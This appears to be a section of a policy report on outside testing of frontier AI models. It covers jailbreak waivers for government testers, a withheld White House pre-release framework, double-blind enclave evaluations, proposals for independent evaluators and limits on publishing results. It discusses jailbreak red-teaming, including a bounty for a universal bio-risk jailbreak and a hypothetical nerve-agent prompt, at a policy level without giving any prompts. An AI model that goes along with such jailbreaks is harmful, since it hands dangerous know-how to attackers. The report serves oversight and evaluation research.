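- a waiver of the terms of service, so that staff can jailbreak models and look for security problems

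At that point it had three such agreements with developers. In May the Commerce Department announced renegotiated agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the centre test their models in classified settings, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

The waivers show that developers can allow these tests when they trust the tester. The ordinary terms are broad enough that even a government laboratory wanted written permission before trying a jailbreak. A university that ran the same test without a waiver could lose its account.

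Confidential sharing gives developers time to fix a flaw and a reason to cooperate. But if the results stay confidential afterwards, buyers cannot find out whether the flaw was serious or whether the developer fixed it. The same slides list reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download those models' weights, so NIST needed no special access to test them and was freer to publish its findings.

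The centre can also use private benchmarks from organisations such as the evaluator METR and the think tank RAND, under separate agreements like the one for DualChem.

### The withheld federal testing framework

Outsiders know even less about the White House's arrangements for testing new models. According to Mondaq, a legal commentary site, an executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that it creates no compulsory licence, but Mondaq suggests developers may find it hard to refuse because they would risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputation.

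Officials finished the framework for these tests around the start of August. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the White House had no plans to publish it and would show it only to companies that might take part.

The non-profit Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that officials are choosing which companies can release products, and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress. The government released 132 pages in mid-September, but according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), they disclosed the framework only "very partly".

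The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the records it had found, despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's index of the 30 records, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), lists:

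| Records | Pages | Main grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies that name the partners cleared for early access to a model | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

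The business information consists of customer lists that companies gave the government. A company can have a fair reason to hide its customers from competitors, but that reason does not apply to the framework, and the government did not claim the business exemption for it. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal as of early November.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal (2026), in *SCOOP*, that "there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark", but none to hide how the programme works. Questions about building weapons could help an attacker, but a rule on how long officials may take to test a model would help much less. Without seeing the framework, outsiders cannot tell what a model has to do to satisfy the government, or whether it has to satisfy the government at all.

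### Double-blind tests with OpenMined

If an evaluator sends its hidden test questions to the developer's computers, the developer might train on them. If the developer sends its model to the evaluator instead, someone might steal it. In March 2026 NIST signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for analysing data without revealing it. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) says the two organisations will study ways to test AI when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential.

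Google tried such a method with OpenMined's software in August. NIST was not one of the partners. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

1. One side rents a computer with a secure enclave, a protected area in which the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software running there, and both sides compare it with the fingerprint they expect.
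3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, both in encrypted form.
4. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. A side can black out secret passages, but the software checks that those passages use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed should get them.

The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, asked it questions from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had seen. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then asked its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google saw neither the questions nor the answers, and that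 the evaluators did not see the weights.

Using an enclave is a real improvement on sending AILuminate's questions through a developer's ordinary service, because the evaluator doesn't have to trust the developer as much. Accidental leaks are common. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on benchmark questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum point out in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that evaluators have long protected such questions with contracts and promises not to keep records, both of which depend on trusting the developer.

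The test still required trust in Google. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against them. In this test, Google owned both the cloud and the model, and its services signed and checked the report on what software was running. Google could not rewrite its model to use only open code in the time available, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could not inspect. Trask and colleagues disclose these limitations and plan to improve on them.

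An enclave also doesn't prove that the developer uploaded the same model it sells. An evaluator could check by asking both versions some non-secret questions and comparing the answers.

The technical report gives no violation rate, so the pilot tested the method but provided no new public information about the model's safety. The encryption slows computation by less than 5%. Legal work and code review took more of the effort, and the largest models would need many linked computers instead of the single processor used in this test. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's institute, used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of public data. Moving from that trial to a private model and a private benchmark took two years.

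### Rules for outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. Disputes over publishing the findings soon followed, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The promises made an older question more pressing, namely what an evaluator needs in order to count as independent. The main proposals answer it differently:

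| Proposal | Access | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | Suitable access to the riskiest models, including versions with fewer safeguards | The developer appoints qualified outsiders, but can go ahead without them if it finds none | The developer can normally delay it by up to 30 business days |
| Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) | Model internals, training processes, company records and staff interviews, depending on the audit | Disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, and waiting periods between industry and audit jobs | A summary or redacted report for the public, and the full report for the board and sometimes regulators |
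| AI Evaluator Forum letter (September 2026) | Models, serious incidents, and the company's training and safety practices | No ownership by AI developers, no other major business with them, and no pay that depends on the findings | The evaluator has full editorial control and discloses its methods, findings and access |
| Kalkar and colleagues (November 2026) | The evaluator states what it needs, and an arbitrator settles disputes | A common fund pays, and its administrator chooses the evaluator | A public statement of the result and its limits, and the full report for the company and an oversight body |

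The EU code gives evaluators' access some legal backing, because signing it is a way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. But it leaves open much of what counts as suitable access. The European Commission's AI Office has also held a workshop on how qualified and independent evaluators should be, and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

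Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, ranging from level one, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly assess one system, to level four, where they could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one and recommend level two as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels three and four are not yet feasible. Labeling audits by level would help buyers, who otherwise cannot tell whether "independently tested" means a week of chatbot conversations or six months inside the company.

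The research non-profit Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. The Forum's standard AEF-1 dates from December 2025, and Transluce's *Governance* describes it as a checklist for independent evaluations. The conditions in the table come from the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to developers.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has large loopholes. The standard covers evaluators' current employment, for example, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not clearly forbid a competitor from controlling them. To illustrate, Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who has given company shares to a sister and receives a generous job offer from the company during the evaluation.

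Waiting periods like those Brundage and colleagues propose would easily close some of these gaps. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address. A developer may not invite back an evaluator that publishes a harsh report, even if the contract gives the evaluator full editorial control. Disclosure does not solve this, because the pressure on the evaluator comes from a decision the developer has not yet made.

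Kalkar and colleagues propose taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer. They compare the present market with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take their securities to another agency if the first refused a top rating. Under their plan, developers would have to pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would assign the evaluators. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding information.

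This is the strongest of the four proposals on independence, but it depends on laws that do not exist. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028. Its law requires auditors to be financially independent, but does not create a fund. California passed a law in September 2026 to approve verification organisations, but it does not require anyone to use them. A single administrator could also come under political or industry pressure, so Kalkar and colleagues want it to have its own governance and annual public audits.

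Professional AI evaluators helped write three of these proposals and would gain work if developers adopted them. Their arguments about access are still persuasive, because a company that controls all the evidence can steer even an honest evaluator's conclusions.

### Which restrictions need a ban on publication

Developers have good reasons to limit testing. In *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, supports outside assessments in suitable cases and asks for them to be secure. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more scrutiny, also accept that many details should stay confidential. But the reasons for restricting access often don't justify forbidding publication.

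Misuse is the most serious concern. If a tester finds a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, publishing the prompt and the answer could help a murderer, while reporting only that 12 of 400 such attempts succeeded would help very little. Government institutes that test AI have reached a similar view. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much openness as possible by default. UK AISI summarises the approach as "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold hazardous data and details of jailbreaks but explain their aims and methods.

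In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that worked on all ten of its questions about biological risks. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement that covered their prompts, the model's answers and all their findings. Keeping a working jailbreak secret was reasonable, but the agreement also stopped participants from saying how many attempts had failed, which protected the company more than the public.

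Security flaws can justify delaying publication. If a chatbot reveals other customers' messages, the developer needs time to repair it before attackers learn the method. The 90 days that researchers gave OpenAI in 2023 and the 30 business days in the EU code are long enough for many repairs, and the code allows longer in exceptional cases. A permanent ban on publication would remove the deadline and much of the pressure to fix the flaw.

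Developers also have reason to fear copying, because a rival can train a cheaper model on a chatbot's answers. In March 2026 NIST was planning guidelines to help developers prevent this. The risk comes mostly from releasing very large numbers of answers, not from publishing a model's violation rate, which nobody could use to rebuild the model. A ban on training competing models addresses the risk directly, as does a limit on how many full answers a tester may release.

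Developers also worry that a careless test will damage their reputation. A tester may use the wrong settings or count polite refusals as violations. Developers would catch many of these mistakes if they could reply before publication, which Brundage et al. and Kalkar et al. both recommend in some form. If a developer still disagrees, it can publish its own settings and answers for readers to compare with the tester's.
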